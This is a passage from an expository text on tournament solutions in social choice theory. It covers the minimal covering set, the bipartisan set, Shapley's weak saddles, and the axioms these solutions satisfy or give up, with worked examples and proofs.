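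The test includes only B and one outsider. Whether x covers y depends on which other alternatives are present, and the other outsiders are absent, so beating one of them can't help an outsider get in.

T6 shows why this differs from repeated elimination. Consider the shortlist {x, y, z}. The outsider x′ beats only x among its members, and z beats both x and x′, so z covers x′. By the same reasoning, x covers y′ and y covers z′. In the full tournament, z doesn't cover x′ because x′ beats z′ and z doesn't. Similarly, z′ is uncovered only because it beats y′, and y′ is uncovered only because it beats x′. Since each copy is uncovered as long as the others are present, repeated elimination can't remove any of them. The covering test compares each copy with the shortlist separately, so it rejects all three.

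The copies can't exclude the originals by the same test. If the shortlist is {x′, y′, z′}, the outsider x beats y′ and z′. Only x′ beats x, and x′ doesn't beat y′, so nothing covers x.

The covering test counts d's victory over e in T5 as a reason to choose d only if e is on the shortlist. Someone might object that a majority's verdict shouldn't become irrelevant because e did badly elsewhere. Brandt's rationale is that an objection should count only if it comes from an alternative that is itself acceptable. This is circular, because what is acceptable depends on which set we are testing. The whole set of alternatives always passes, since it leaves nothing out. That is why Dutta's definition asks for the smallest covering set, and why it matters that there is only one.

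### The covering sets of T5

To check that {a, b, c} is a covering set of T5, we add each outsider in turn:

- With d added, d beats only b. Since a beats both d and b, a covers d.
- With e added, e beats only a. Since c beats both e and a, c covers e.

The set is also internally stable, because a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so none of the three covers another.

No smaller set is a covering set. Suppose some member t of a covering set beats all the other members. If an outsider beat t, any member that covered the outsider would also have to beat t, and none does. So t beats every outsider too, which makes it a Condorcet winner. T5 has no Condorcet winner, so no covering set of T5 has a member that beats all the others. This rules out every set with one or two members and every set of three whose results form a ranking.

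The only other candidates with three members are three-way cycles. T5 has four of these, and all but {a, b, c} fail:

| Cycle | Outsider that remains uncovered | Why |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, e | c | only b beats c, and b doesn't beat a |
| a, d, e | c | c beats all three |
| b, c, d | a | only c beats a, and c doesn't beat b |

The minimal covering set of T5 is {a, b, c}. The larger set {a, b, c, d} is also externally stable, because c covers e in the full tournament, but {a, b, c, e} is not. If we add d to it, d beats b and e directly and reaches c through b and a through e, so d is uncovered. Adding an alternative to a covering set can therefore destroy its external stability.

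### The general operation

The covering test uses UC only to decide whether to accept an outsider, and any other rule could make that decision. Brandt turned this observation into a general operation. Starting from a tournament solution S, it works as follows:

1. Take a set B of alternatives and an outsider x.
2. Apply S to B together with x. If S doesn't choose x, then B has an answer to x.
3. Call B *S-stable* if it has an answer to every outsider.
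4. Return the smallest S-stable set.

If there is always exactly one smallest S-stable set, then S *generates* the solution that returns it. Brandt writes this solution as Ŝ. The UC-stable sets are the covering sets, so UC generates MC.

The idea goes back to the *stable sets* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in their theory of games in 1944. A set is stable if no member beats another member and each outsider loses to at least one member. In a tournament, one of any two alternatives beats the other, so a stable set can have only one member, and that member must beat everything else. A tournament therefore has a stable set only if it has a Condorcet winner, and the three-way cycle, for example, has no stable set.

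Brandt keeps the structure of von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition but changes the test for rejecting an outsider. In their definition, an outsider is rejected if any member of the set beats it. In Brandt's, it is rejected if S does not select it after it joins the set. If S is UC, this means that a single member must beat both the outsider and everything in the set that the outsider beats.

*On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt and colleagues, combines internal and external stability in one formula. A set B is S-stable in this stricter sense if

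B = {x : S chooses x from B ∪ {x}}.

If x is already in B, adding it changes nothing, so the formula means that S chooses every member of B from B. If x is outside B, the formula means that S rejects x when x is added to B.

The operation can remove an inconsistency from a choice rule. In Brandt and Harrenstein's counterexample to γ̂, the rule chooses only x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, but all three alternatives from {x, y, z}. The set {x} is stable under this rule because the rule rejects y and z when each is compared with x alone. The generated rule therefore chooses only x from the triple, as it does from the two pairs.

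A second generator shows how much the operation can narrow a choice. This rule drops an alternative only if it loses to all the others, so it never removes more than one. A set B is stable under the rule if each outsider, when added to B, loses to every member of B. This is the condition that defines the top cycle, so the rule generates the top cycle. For example, suppose p beats q, r and s, q beats r and s, and r beats s. The original rule removes only s, but the generated rule chooses only p, because q, r and s each lose to p when compared with it alone.

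This also explains why MC lies inside the top cycle. An alternative that loses to all the others beats nothing, so every other alternative covers it. UC therefore rejects everything that the cautious rule rejects, so every set that is stable under the cautious rule is a covering set. The top cycle is stable under that rule, and MC lies inside it because MC is the smallest covering set.

The operation doesn't always produce a unique smallest stable set. Brandt and colleagues describe a rule on three alternatives that chooses only y from {x, y, z} and chooses everything from any smaller set. Then {x, y} is stable because the rule rejects z from the triple, and {y, z} is stable because it rejects x. Neither contains a smaller stable set, so there are two smallest stable sets. Brandt also found that under the Copeland rule, which chooses the alternatives with the most victories, some tournaments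 have several smallest externally stable sets, and some have no set that is both internally and externally stable.

### Why the minimal covering set lies inside the iterated uncovered set

Brandt proves that every round of repeated elimination leaves a covering set. Since MC lies inside every covering set, it lies inside the iterated uncovered set.

The first round leaves UC. Each alternative outside UC is covered by some member of UC, and that member still covers it when the other alternatives outside UC are removed. So UC is a covering set.

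For later rounds, suppose that B is a covering set and let C be the uncovered set of B. We need to show that C is also a covering set of the whole tournament. If an outsider x belongs to B, then some member of C covers it, as in the first round. If x lies outside B, some b in B covers x. If b belongs to C, nothing more is needed. Otherwise, some c in C covers b within B. We can show that c covers x too:

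- Suppose x beat c. Since b covers x, b would have to beat c as well. But c covers b, so c beats b. This is a contradiction, so c beats x.
- Suppose x beats some z in C. Since b covers x, b beats z. Since c covers b, c beats z too.

Therefore c beats x and everything in C that x beats, so C is a covering set. The same argument applies to each remaining round.

The minimal covering set (MC) can be strictly smaller than the iterated uncovered set. In T6, the iterated uncovered set contains all six alternatives, while MC is {x, y, z}. In T5, the two sets are equal. *Dynamic stable set as a tournament solution* (Vartiainen, 2014) reports Dutta's result that the iterated uncovered set is the largest set that is both internally and externally stable. MC is the smallest such set.

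The same facts show that the iterated set satisfies inheritance. Call the iterated set U, and suppose that someone removes some alternatives outside it. Could a later round of elimination now remove a member u of U? That would require some remaining alternative r to cover u. If r were in U, this would contradict internal stability. If r were outside U, some member of U would cover r, and so would cover u as well, which again contradicts internal stability. So every member of U survives every round. Repetition has exchanged one pair of axioms for another:

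| Axiom | Uncovered set | Iterated uncovered set |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | yes | no |
| Weak superset property | yes | no |
| Inheritance | no | yes |
| Idempotence | no | yes |

### One condition or two

Dutta's original definition of a covering set required both internal and external stability, while Brandt's requires only external stability. In T5, {a, b, c}, {a, b, c, d} and the full set are all externally stable, so all three are covering sets under Brandt's definition. Only {a, b, c} is also internally stable, because a covers d in {a, b, c, d} and c covers e in the full set.

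The smallest set is the same under both definitions. Suppose that B is the smallest externally stable set but isn't internally stable. Then the uncovered set of B is smaller than B and, by the proof above, also externally stable in the whole tournament, which contradicts the assumption that B is the smallest. So B must be internally stable and meets Dutta's definition as well. No smaller set can meet his definition, because every set that does is externally stable. Brandt and Fischer credit Jean-François Laslier's 1997 book on tournament solutions with this simplification, which means that one only has to check external stability to find the smallest set. Larger externally stable sets aren't necessarily internally stable.

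### Covering sets as outcomes of bargaining

Vartiainen gives covering sets a strategic interpretation. Some alternative starts as the status quo, and any majority can replace it with another alternative. If nobody challenges the status quo, the group adopts it. A majority that thinks ahead will challenge the status quo only if it expects to prefer the final result.

If people treat each alternative in the same way however it came up, the theory leads back to the stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In a tournament without a Condorcet winner, no such set exists. Vartiainen's solution is to give the group a memory, so that whether an alternative is final can depend on the sequence of proposals that led to it. He then imposes two conditions:

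- If the current alternative isn't final, some alternative beats it and would be final if proposed next.
- If the current alternative is final, no chain of further proposals leads to another final alternative that beats it and everything proposed in between.

In a three-way cycle where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, memory makes it possible to settle on any of the three. Suppose x is on the table and someone challenges it with z, which a majority prefers. The group treats z as temporary and accepts the next proposal, y, which beats z. The challenge has then replaced x with y, although a majority prefers x to y. Once y is on the table, the group protects it in the same way. Challenging y with x leads to z, which loses to y. So x is final in the first case and temporary in the second, although the majority results are the same.

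Vartiainen proved that a set of alternatives can be the full set of possible outcomes exactly when, for every member x and every alternative y that beats x, the set contains some z that beats y and loses to x. Every set that is both internally and externally stable has this property. If y is a member, internal stability means that y doesn't cover x, so the set contains some z that x beats and y doesn't. If y is an outsider, external stability means that some member covers y. If y covered x, that member would cover x too, which internal stability rules out, so the set again contains such a z.

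For {a, b, c} in T5, the replies are:

| Accepted alternative | Challenge | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| a | c or e | b |
| b | a or d | c |
| c | b | a |

The alternative d can't be an outcome in T5. When a challenges d, the reply must beat a and lose to d, and only e does both, so d can be an outcome only if e can. But when c challenges e, the reply must beat c and lose to e. Only b beats c, and b also beats e, so neither e nor d can be an outcome, and {a, b, c} is the only possible set of outcomes. The covering test also excludes d because its only defense depends on e, which has no defense of its own.

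This interpretation supports covering sets in general more than the smallest one. Vartiainen proved that the largest possible set of outcomes is the iterated uncovered set, so in T6, x′ can be the outcome of bargaining even though it isn't in MC. Some possible sets of outcomes aren't covering sets. Suppose five alternatives stand in a circle and each beats the next two, while a sixth beats only the first and third. The five have a reply to every challenge, including those from the sixth, so they can be the complete set of outcomes. But the sixth reaches the second through the first, and the fourth and fifth through the third, so none of the five covers it and they don't form a covering set.

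## Why is there always exactly one minimal covering set?

The whole set of alternatives is a covering set, so every tournament has at least one covering set that contains no smaller covering set. But this doesn't rule out several such sets, and Dutta's definition works only if one covering set lies inside all the others.

Similar definitions often fail to give a unique smallest set. Suppose we require only that each outsider lose to at least one member of the shortlist. In T5, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {c, d} all meet this requirement. No single alternative does, because T5 has no Condorcet winner, so there are four smallest sets. Two of them, {a, b} and {c, d}, have no member in common.

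Small examples can also mislead. Brandt conjectured that using the Banks set as the generator in place of UC always gives exactly one smallest stable set. Brandt and colleagues report that this is false, but the known counterexample has about 10¹³⁶ alternatives, and extensive computer searches have never found a concrete one. So we need a proof that there is always exactly one minimal covering set, and one such proof uses a simple game.

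### The tournament game

In the *tournament game*, two players each name an alternative at the same time. If they name the same one, neither gains anything. Otherwise, the player whose alternative beats the other's wins 1 from the opponent. This is the earlier contest between two parties with payoffs added. For a three-way cycle, the game is rock paper scissors.

Without a Condorcet winner, every fixed choice loses to some alternative. A player can instead choose at random, using a lottery that assigns each alternative a probability. Let the *score* of x against a lottery be the probability that x beats the alternative drawn, minus the probability that x loses to it. A lottery is an *equilibrium* if no alternative has a positive score against it. If both players use such a lottery, neither can gain by switching. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists.

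In T5, the lottery that gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each is an equilibrium:

| Choice | Against a | Against b | Against c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| e | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, and independently Fisher and Ryan, proved in the early 1990s that every tournament game has exactly one equilibrium. The *bipartisan set* (BP) is the set of alternatives with positive probability in that equilibrium. In T5, BP is {a, b, c}. All three have the same probability even though c has three victories and a and b have two each, so the probabilities don't measure how strong the alternatives are. Brandt and colleagues note that a rule choosing only the most probable alternatives would violate monotonicity.

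### Why there is only one equilibrium

Thananopavarn (2024), in *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants*, gives a short proof based on odd and even numbers.

Suppose that p and q are both equilibria. No alternative has a positive score against p, so a player who uses q against p cannot gain on average. Similarly, a player who uses p against q cannot gain on average. One player's gain is the other's loss, so both averages are zero. Since no alternative has a positive score against p, the average can be zero only if every alternative that q uses scores zero against p. The same holds with p and q reversed.

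Now let M be the set of all alternatives whose score against p is zero. Both p and q use only members of M. If x is in M, it is as likely to win against p as to lose. The probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie add up to 1, and a tie occurs when p draws x itself. So for each x in M:

p(x) + 2 × (total probability of the members of M that x beats) = 1

This gives one equation for each unknown probability. In the equation for x, the coefficient of x's own probability is 1, and every other coefficient is 0 or 2. The determinant is found by adding and subtracting products of these coefficients. One is the product of all the 1s, and every other product includes a 0 or a 2, so it is even. The determinant is therefore odd, so it isn't zero, and the equations have exactly one solution.

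We still have to show that q solves the same equations. The solution p consists of fractions, because the coefficients are whole numbers. Write the fractions over their lowest common denominator n. In each equation, a numerator plus an even number then equals n. If n were even, every numerator would be even too, and n would not be the lowest common denominator. So n is odd, and every numerator is odd and therefore not zero, which means p uses every member of M. By the first part of the proof, every member of M then has a score of zero against q, so q solves the same equations and must equal p.

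The proof also shows that BP always has an odd number of members, because the numerators are odd and add up to n, which is also odd. *Probabilities within optimal strategies for tournament games* proves that no alternative has a probability above 1/3 unless it is a Condorcet winner. In T5, all three members of BP have a probability of exactly 1/3.

### Every covering set contains the bipartisan set

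Let B be a covering set, and let p be the equilibrium of the game in which both players must choose from B. Then p is still an equilibrium when the players may choose any alternative.

Take any outsider x. Some member y of B covers x when x joins B. Compare how x and y do against each member of B:

- Against y itself, x loses and y ties.
- Against any other member that x beats, y wins too.
- Against any other member that beats x, y can't do worse than x.

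So x's score against p is no higher than y's, which is at most zero. No outsider has a positive score against p, so p is an equilibrium of the whole game. The whole game has only one equilibrium, so it must be p, and every alternative it uses is in B. Dutta and Laslier's *Comparison functions and choice correspondences* (1999) uses this argument in a more general setting.

Every covering set therefore contains BP, so any two covering sets share at least one member. This also makes T5 quick to check. We already know that {a, b, c} is a covering set, and since it equals BP, every other covering set must contain it. We therefore do not need to rule out smaller candidates one by one.

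BP isn't always equal to the minimal covering set. In the earlier example, five alternatives form a circle in which each beats the next two, and a sixth beats only the first and third. Within the circle, each alternative beats two of the others and loses to two, so a lottery that gives each of the five probability 1/5 is an equilibrium among them. The sixth wins against this lottery with probability 2/5 and loses with probability 3/5, so BP is the circle of five. But no member of the circle covers the sixth, so the circle is not a covering set. Every covering set must contain all five, so the only one is the full set of six.

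BP can reject an alternative for losing on average to several others, while the covering test requires a single member that beats both the alternative and everything the alternative beats. BP is itself a tournament solution, and Brandl and Brandt proved that none of its strict refinements satisfies inheritance.

### Why two covering sets have a covering set in common

To prove that the smallest covering set is unique, we need to know that any two covering sets overlap and that their shared members form a covering set themselves. Overlap alone isn't enough, because the earlier rule has two smallest stable sets, {x, y} and {y, z}, that share y. Brandt proved a general version of the second claim, and for UC the proof is short.

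Let B and C be covering sets, and let D be their intersection. Suppose D is not a covering set. Then there is an alternative x outside D that no member of D covers in D ∪ {x}. Let Q be the set of members of D that x beats. Q isn't empty, because if x lost to every member of D, each of them would cover it.

Let B* be the members of B that beat everything in Q, and let C* be the members of C that do. The proof now has three steps:

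1. **B\* and C\* have no member in common.** A common member y would be in D. If y beat x, it would cover x in D together with x, which we have ruled out. If x beat y, then y would be in Q and would have to beat itself.
2. **Neither is empty.** Since x is not in D, it is missing from B or C. Suppose it is missing from B. Some y in B then covers x, so y beats everything in Q and belongs to B\*. By the first step, y is not in C. Some z in C therefore covers y, so z also beats everything in Q and belongs to C\*. If x is missing from C instead, the same argument works with B and C exchanged.
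3. **Each is a covering set of the smaller tournament made up of B\* and C\*.** Take any z in C\*. It isn't in B, because then it would be in B\* too. So some y in B covers z when z joins B. Since z beats everything in Q, so does y, and y is in B\*. Therefore B\* has a member that covers z. The same argument shows that C\* has a member that covers each alternative in B\*.

So B\* and C\* are disjoint covering sets of the same tournament. But both must contain that tournament's bipartisan set, which is a contradiction. Therefore D is a covering set.

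A tournament has finitely many covering sets, and the intersection of any two is also a covering set. The intersection of all of them is therefore a covering set contained in every covering set, so it is the unique minimal one.

For example, suppose that x, y and z form a cycle and that v and w both lose to all three. Then {x, y, z, v} and {x, y, z, w} are both covering sets, and neither contains the other. Their intersection, {x, y, z}, is the minimal covering set.

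Brandt proved the intersection step for a family of generators that includes the Banks set. For any generator in that family, if the intersection of two stable sets is not stable, then some tournament has two disjoint stable sets. The huge counterexample therefore implies that such a pair exists for the Banks set, whereas the bipartisan set rules it out for UC.

### A proof without the game

Dutta's original proof used only the definition of covering. He showed by induction on the number of alternatives that any two covering sets overlap. Because he also required covering sets to be internally stable, he proved only that the intersection of two of them contains a covering set, not that it is one. Laslier later found a simpler proof that needs only external stability, and Dutta and Laslier adapted it.

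Let B and C be covering sets, and let x be any alternative missing from at least one of them, say B. Some x₁ in B covers x when x is added to B. If x₁ is not in C, some x₂ in C covers x₁ when x₁ is added to C. If x₂ is not in B, some x₃ in B covers x₂ when x₂ is added to B, and so on. The chain alternates between the two sets until it reaches an alternative in both.

The chain must end, because each alternative in it beats all the earlier ones, so none can appear twice. Two arguments show this:

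- **Same set.** For example, x₃ beats x₁. We know that x₂ beats x₁, which is in B, and x₃ beats everything in B that x₂ beats.
- **Different sets.** For example, x₄ beats x₁. If x₁ beat x₄, which is in C, then x₂ would beat x₄ as well. But x₄ beats x₂ by the previous argument.

The same arguments work for chains of any length when repeated. Let y be the alternative at the end of the chain. Then x₁ beats everything that x beats in the intersection of B and C, and so does each later alternative up to y. Also, y beats x. This is immediate if y is x₁. Otherwise, if x beat y, then x₁ would beat y too, but y beats x₁. So y covers x when x is added to the intersection, and the intersection is therefore a covering set.

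T5 shows why the argument needs covering. Under the weaker test, where each outsider only has to lose to some member, the chain between {a, b} and {c, d} can go on forever: c beats a, b beats c, d beats b, a beats d, and c beats a again.

The chain proof is shorter and more elementary than the game proof. It also works when alternatives can tie, where the game can have several equilibria. But the game proof gives more information, because it identifies a specific set that every covering set contains.

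### Shapley's weak saddle

The game also provides another definition of the minimal covering set. In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley tried to solve games between two opponents without using lotteries. Some of these games have a *saddle point*, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have none, so Shapley replaced the pair of choices with a pair of sets, one for each player.

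As in the contest between two parties, one choice weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, but here the comparison is only against a given set of the opponent's options. De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000), in *Choosing from a weighted tournament*, call a pair of sets, one for each player, a *weak generalized saddle point* if every choice outside a player's set is weakly dominated by some choice inside it, against the opponent's set. A *weak saddle* is a weak generalized saddle point that contains no smaller one.

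In T5, let both players have the set {a, b, c}. The earlier table shows how each choice does against its members:

- a and d both beat b and lose to c, but against a, a ties and d loses. So a weakly dominates d.
- c and e both beat a and lose to b, but against c, c ties and e loses. So c weakly dominates e.

These are the same pairs as in the covering test, and this is true in general. Suppose that y is in B, x is outside it, and y weakly dominates x relative to B. Since y ties against itself, x cannot beat y and so loses to it. Also, y must beat every other member of B that x beats. So y covers x when x is added to B. The converse follows from the comparison we used to show that every covering set contains BP. Therefore, giving both players the set B produces a weak generalized saddle point exactly when B is a covering set.

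A weak saddle has one set for each player, and the two sets can differ. A zero-sum game can also have several weak saddles. Duggan and Le Breton (1996), in *Dutta's minimal covering set and Shapley's saddles*, proved that there is exactly one for a class of games that includes tournament games. In a symmetric game, swapping the two sets of a weak saddle gives a weak saddle, so if there is only one, its two sets must be the same. That set is the minimal covering set, so the theorem gives another proof that every tournament has exactly one minimal covering set.

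Allowing lotteries as dominating strategies makes no difference to this result. Suppose a lottery weakly dominates an outsider x. If x beats a member of the set, the lottery must beat that member for certain, so every alternative in the lottery must beat it. So x cannot beat any alternative in the lottery, because that alternative would then have to beat itself. Each alternative in the lottery therefore covers x on its own. Duggan and Le Breton's later article, *Mixed refinements of Shapley's saddles and weak tournaments* (2001), reports that this version of the weak saddle also equals the minimal covering set when there are no ties.

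If the lottery must instead do strictly better than x against every member of the set, the result is the top cycle. Nothing can do better than a certain win, so this test never rejects an outsider that beats a member of the set. It rejects any outsider that loses to all of them, because a lottery over the whole set has some chance of a tie against each member.

When two parties choose platforms, the weak saddle gives each a reason to stay inside the minimal covering set only if it expects the other to do the same. In T5, for example, a party whose opponent might run on e may have reason to choose d, which beats e. But a party that uses the equilibrium lottery, choosing among a, b and c with equal probability, is at least as likely to win as to lose, whatever its opponent does.

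## Which axioms does the minimal covering set satisfy, and which does it give up?

Every tournament has exactly one minimal covering set, so MC is a tournament solution and we can test it against the axioms. Most of the proofs use the fact that MC lies inside every covering set, so we can show that MC excludes an alternative by finding one covering set that doesn't contain that alternative.

MC is Condorcet-consistent. If x beats every other option, then x covers any other option y in {x, y}, so {x} is a covering set and MC chooses only x. MC also never chooses a Pareto-dominated option, because it refines UC, which never does.

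### Axioms that MC takes over from UC

**Monotonicity.** Suppose b beats a, and then enough voters change their minds that a beats b. If MC rejects a after the change, it also rejected a before. To prove this, let B be the minimal covering set after the change, with a outside it. Some y in B covers a when a is added to B. Before the change, a had one fewer victory, so y covered it then too. Each of the other alternatives outside B was also covered when added to B, because those comparisons don't involve a. B was therefore already a covering set, and MC rejected a.

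The iterated uncovered set fails this axiom because one extra victory can start a different chain of eliminations, whereas the covering test involves no such chain.

**Composition-consistency.** Suppose the alternatives fall into components, and treat each component as a single alternative. Let P be the minimal covering set of this smaller tournament. From each component in P, take that component's own minimal covering set, and let M be all the alternatives collected in this way. Any outsider x fails the covering test against M:

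- If x belongs to a component outside P, some component in P covers that component, and any member of M from the covering component covers x.
- If x belongs to a component in P, some member of M from the same component covers x there. The two have identical results against everything else, so it covers x in the larger test too.

So M is a covering set. It is also the smallest, because a smaller one would give a smaller covering set of either the tournament of components or one of the components.

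Brandt proved general versions of both results. If a generator is monotonic and always has exactly one smallest stable set, the solution it generates is also monotonic. The same holds for composition-consistency.

An election from *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* shows what the second axiom adds. The candidates p₁ and p₂ belong to the same party, and every voter ranks them next to each other:

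| 3 voters | 2 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | p₂ | q | r |
| p₂ | p₁ | r | p₂ |
| q | q | p₂ | p₁ |
| r | r | p₁ | q |

The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choices. It eliminates p₂ first, then r, and elects p₁, although nine of the twelve voters prefer p₂ to p₁. The party wins whether or not it runs both candidates, but its weaker candidate gets the seat. In the majority tournament, the party's candidates beat q, q beats r, and r beats the party's candidates. MC chooses p₂, q and r, so the party stays in contention with its stronger candidate.

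**Regularity.** In a regular tournament, the lottery that gives every alternative the same probability is the only equilibrium of the tournament game. The bipartisan set therefore contains every alternative, and so does MC.

### Axioms that MC gains

**The strong superset property.** This is equivalent to the weak superset property plus idempotence, so we can prove those two instead.

The minimal covering set satisfies the weak superset property, which means that removing unchosen alternatives never causes another unchosen alternative to be chosen. Let M be the minimal covering set of the full tournament. If we remove some alternatives outside M, each remaining alternative x outside M is still covered in M ∪ {x}, because the removal doesn't change that subtournament. So M is still a covering set, and it contains the new minimal covering set.

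To prove idempotence, let C be a covering set of the tournament restricted to M. As in the argument about repeated elimination, if b in M covers an outsider x, and c in C covers b, then c also covers x. So C is a covering set of the full tournament, and since M is the smallest such set, C must equal M.

MC satisfies the axiom **γ̂**, which means that if it chooses the same set X from A and from B, it also chooses X from their union. Any alternative in the union but outside X belongs to A or B, so some member of X covers it when it is added to X. X is therefore a covering set of the union. A smaller covering set of the union would also be a covering set of A, which is impossible because X is the smallest one. Brandt and Harrenstein showed that the same argument works for every generated solution.

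UC fails γ̂ as well as the strong superset property. It chooses {a, b, c} from both {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, c, e}, but {a, b, c, d} from their union, T5. The iterated uncovered set fails γ̂ in T6. It chooses {x, y, z} from both {x, y, z, x′, y′} and {x, y, z, z′}, but all six alternatives from their union.

Brandt and Harrenstein say that the iterated uncovered set satisfies the strong superset property and fails only γ̂. The earlier tournament with the seventh alternative w is a counterexample to the claim about the strong superset property, because removing the unchosen w brings all three copies back into the choice set.

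MC satisfies both axioms, so it is stable.

### The price is expansion

MC strictly refines UC and is Condorcet-consistent, so by Moulin's theorem it must violate expansion. In T5, for example, the alternative d belongs to two three-way cycles, {b, c, d} and {a, d, e}, so MC chooses d from both sets. Their union is T5, but MC chooses only a, b and c from T5.

No cleverer rule could avoid this loss while keeping the other advantages. By Moulin's theorem, a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies expansion must choose everything in UC. By Brandt and Geist's theorem, a rule that never chooses a Pareto-dominated option can choose only members of UC. The only tournament solution that does both is UC itself, which lacks the strong superset property. So a tournament solution can have at most two of these three properties:

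| Solution | Expansion | Strong superset property | Never chooses a Pareto-dominated option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | yes | yes | no |
| Uncovered set | yes | no | yes |
| Minimal covering set | no | yes | yes |

Since Pareto-dominated choices are so hard to defend, the real choice is between expansion and the strong superset property.

### The case for expansion

The best argument for expansion is that it lets a group justify its choices by preferences between individual alternatives. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) studies rules that choose every alternative to which no other is strictly preferred. The preference may depend on which alternatives are available, but a strict preference for x over y must persist when other alternatives are removed. A 2008 theorem by Christopher Tyson implies that a rule works like this exactly when it satisfies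 expansion.

For UC, the preference is covering. We can find it by drawing an arrow from each alternative to those it beats and erasing every arrow that is part of a three-way cycle. In T5 this leaves only the arrow from c to e. The group can therefore tell the supporters of e that it rejected e because c covers e.

The supporters of d can't be given any single alternative as the reason MC rejects d from T5. Such a reason would still apply in any smaller set containing d and that alternative, but MC chooses d from both {b, c, d} and {a, d, e}, which together include all four of d's rivals.

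Brandt and Dong also define a minimal repair, which adds just enough alternatives to a rule's choices to make the rule satisfy expansion. The repair adds x whenever, for each rival, the rule chooses x from some subset of the available alternatives that contains that rival. Repairing MC gives UC. If x is uncovered, then x either beats or shares a three-way cycle with each rival, and MC chooses x from that pair or cycle. If some y covers x, then y also covers x in every smaller set containing both, so MC never chooses x from any of those sets.

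A defender of MC can answer that the sets that favor d leave out relevant evidence. In {b, c, d}, d survives because a is absent. In {a, d, e}, d survives because e beats a, but c, which covers e, is absent. MC excludes d because a covers it once the group has settled on {a, b, c}. This is still a reason to reject d, though it is harder to explain because it refers to the whole shortlist.

### The case for the strong superset property

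When a rule violates the strong superset property, people can influence the result by nominating options that can't win. Suppose a committee is choosing from {a, b, c, d} using UC, which would return {a, b, c}. A member who favors d can propose e. UC rejects e but now returns {a, b, c, d}. Under MC, adding or withdrawing a rejected option never changes the chosen set. Brandt's *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) describes the axiom as protection against this sort of agenda manipulation.

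The axiom is demanding, and many familiar voting rules fail it. Brandt and Harrenstein proved that every scoring rule does, meaning every rule that gives points for each position on a ballot. In their example, six voters rank three options:

- three voters: p, r, q
- two voters: q, p, r
- one voter: r, q, p

With two points for first place and one for second, p gets eight points and q and r get five each, so p wins. If r withdraws, three voters prefer p and three prefer q, so both win. A supporter of scoring rules can say that the rankings of r are useful evidence, because p did much better against r than q did. Removing a losing option would then remove information, and the result may reasonably change.

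UC and MC therefore differ on whether rejected alternatives count as evidence about the rest. They do under UC, which is why d's victory over e matters. This is reasonable if the set of options is fixed and nobody can add to it strategically, and satisfying expansion then has no drawback. If people can easily add proposals, the strong superset property seems more valuable, because a rule that violates it gives them an easy way to change the shortlist. MC's violation of expansion matters only when someone has the power to split the options into separate contests.

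### Dutta's characterization

Dutta gave an axiomatic characterization of MC in his 1988 article. Brandt's version of it uses two conditions:

1. The rule satisfies the strong superset property.
2. Whenever the rule rejects exactly one alternative, some other alternative covers it.

MC is the finest tournament solution that satisfies both, so every other solution that satisfies them chooses every member of MC.

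MC satisfies the second condition because, if it rejects only x, the other alternatives form a covering set, so one of them covers x. Now take any rule that satisfies both conditions, let B be its choice from some tournament, and let x be any alternative outside B. If we remove every other alternative outside B, the rule still chooses B by the strong superset property. It now rejects only x, so by the second condition some member of B covers x. This is true of every x outside B, so B is a covering set and contains MC.

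The theorem resembles Moulin's characterization of UC. UC is the smallest solution that satisfies Moulin's axioms, which describe when a rule must choose an alternative. Here the second condition limits when a rule may reject an alternative, and the strong superset property extends that limit from one rejection to many.

The second condition is more debatable. The bipartisan set violates it in the earlier example with a circle of five alternatives and a sixth, where it rejects only the sixth although nothing covers it. Anyone who thinks a poor average is reason enough to reject an alternative will not accept the condition. Under a stricter condition, where a rule may reject a single alternative only when that alternative loses to all the others, the finest solution with the strong superset property is the top cycle.

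### Explaining choices by a preference between sets

A group may have a best set of alternatives even when its majority preferences form a cycle and no single alternative is best. Brandt and Harrenstein call a rule *set-rationalizable* if, for some preference relation over sets of alternatives, the rule always chooses the one available set to which no other available set is preferred. As noted earlier, this is equivalent to the strong superset property.

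We say that X is preferred to Y if the rule chooses exactly X from the union of X and Y. If the rule chooses X from A, and Y is any other subset of A, the strong superset property implies that the rule still chooses X after we remove everything outside X and Y. So X is preferred to every other subset of A.

For the converse, suppose some preference over sets explains the rule's choices. If we remove unchosen alternatives, the chosen set is still available, and there are no new sets to compare it with. No available set is preferred to it, so the rule must choose it again.

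In the cycle where a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, MC's choices imply that {a} is preferred to {b}, {b} to {c}, and {c} to {a}, so the single alternatives still form a cycle. But MC chooses all three alternatives when all are available, so {a, b, c} is preferred to every single alternative and every pair, which makes it the best set.

UC's choices can't be explained as picking the best available set. UC chooses {a, b, c, d} from T5, so that set would have to be the best one in T5. It would then still be the best when only a, b, c and d are available, but UC chooses {a, b, c} from those four.

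Set-rationalizability shows that a rule's choices are consistent with one another, not that they are good, because the preference over sets comes from those choices. The trivial rule that always chooses everything is set-rationalizable too, by a preference for larger sets.

### Manipulation in Kelly's sense

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule always picks a single winner and any of three or more options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Tournament solutions return sets of options, so whether misreporting helps a voter depends on how voters compare sets.

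Under the cautious comparison mentioned earlier, which Jerry Kelly introduced in 1977, a voter prefers the set X to the set Y if they like everything in X at least as much as everything in Y, and something in X more than something in Y. This comparison suits voters who know nothing about how the group will pick a single winner from the chosen set. A rule is *Kelly-strategyproof* if no voter can get a set they prefer in this sense by submitting a false ranking.

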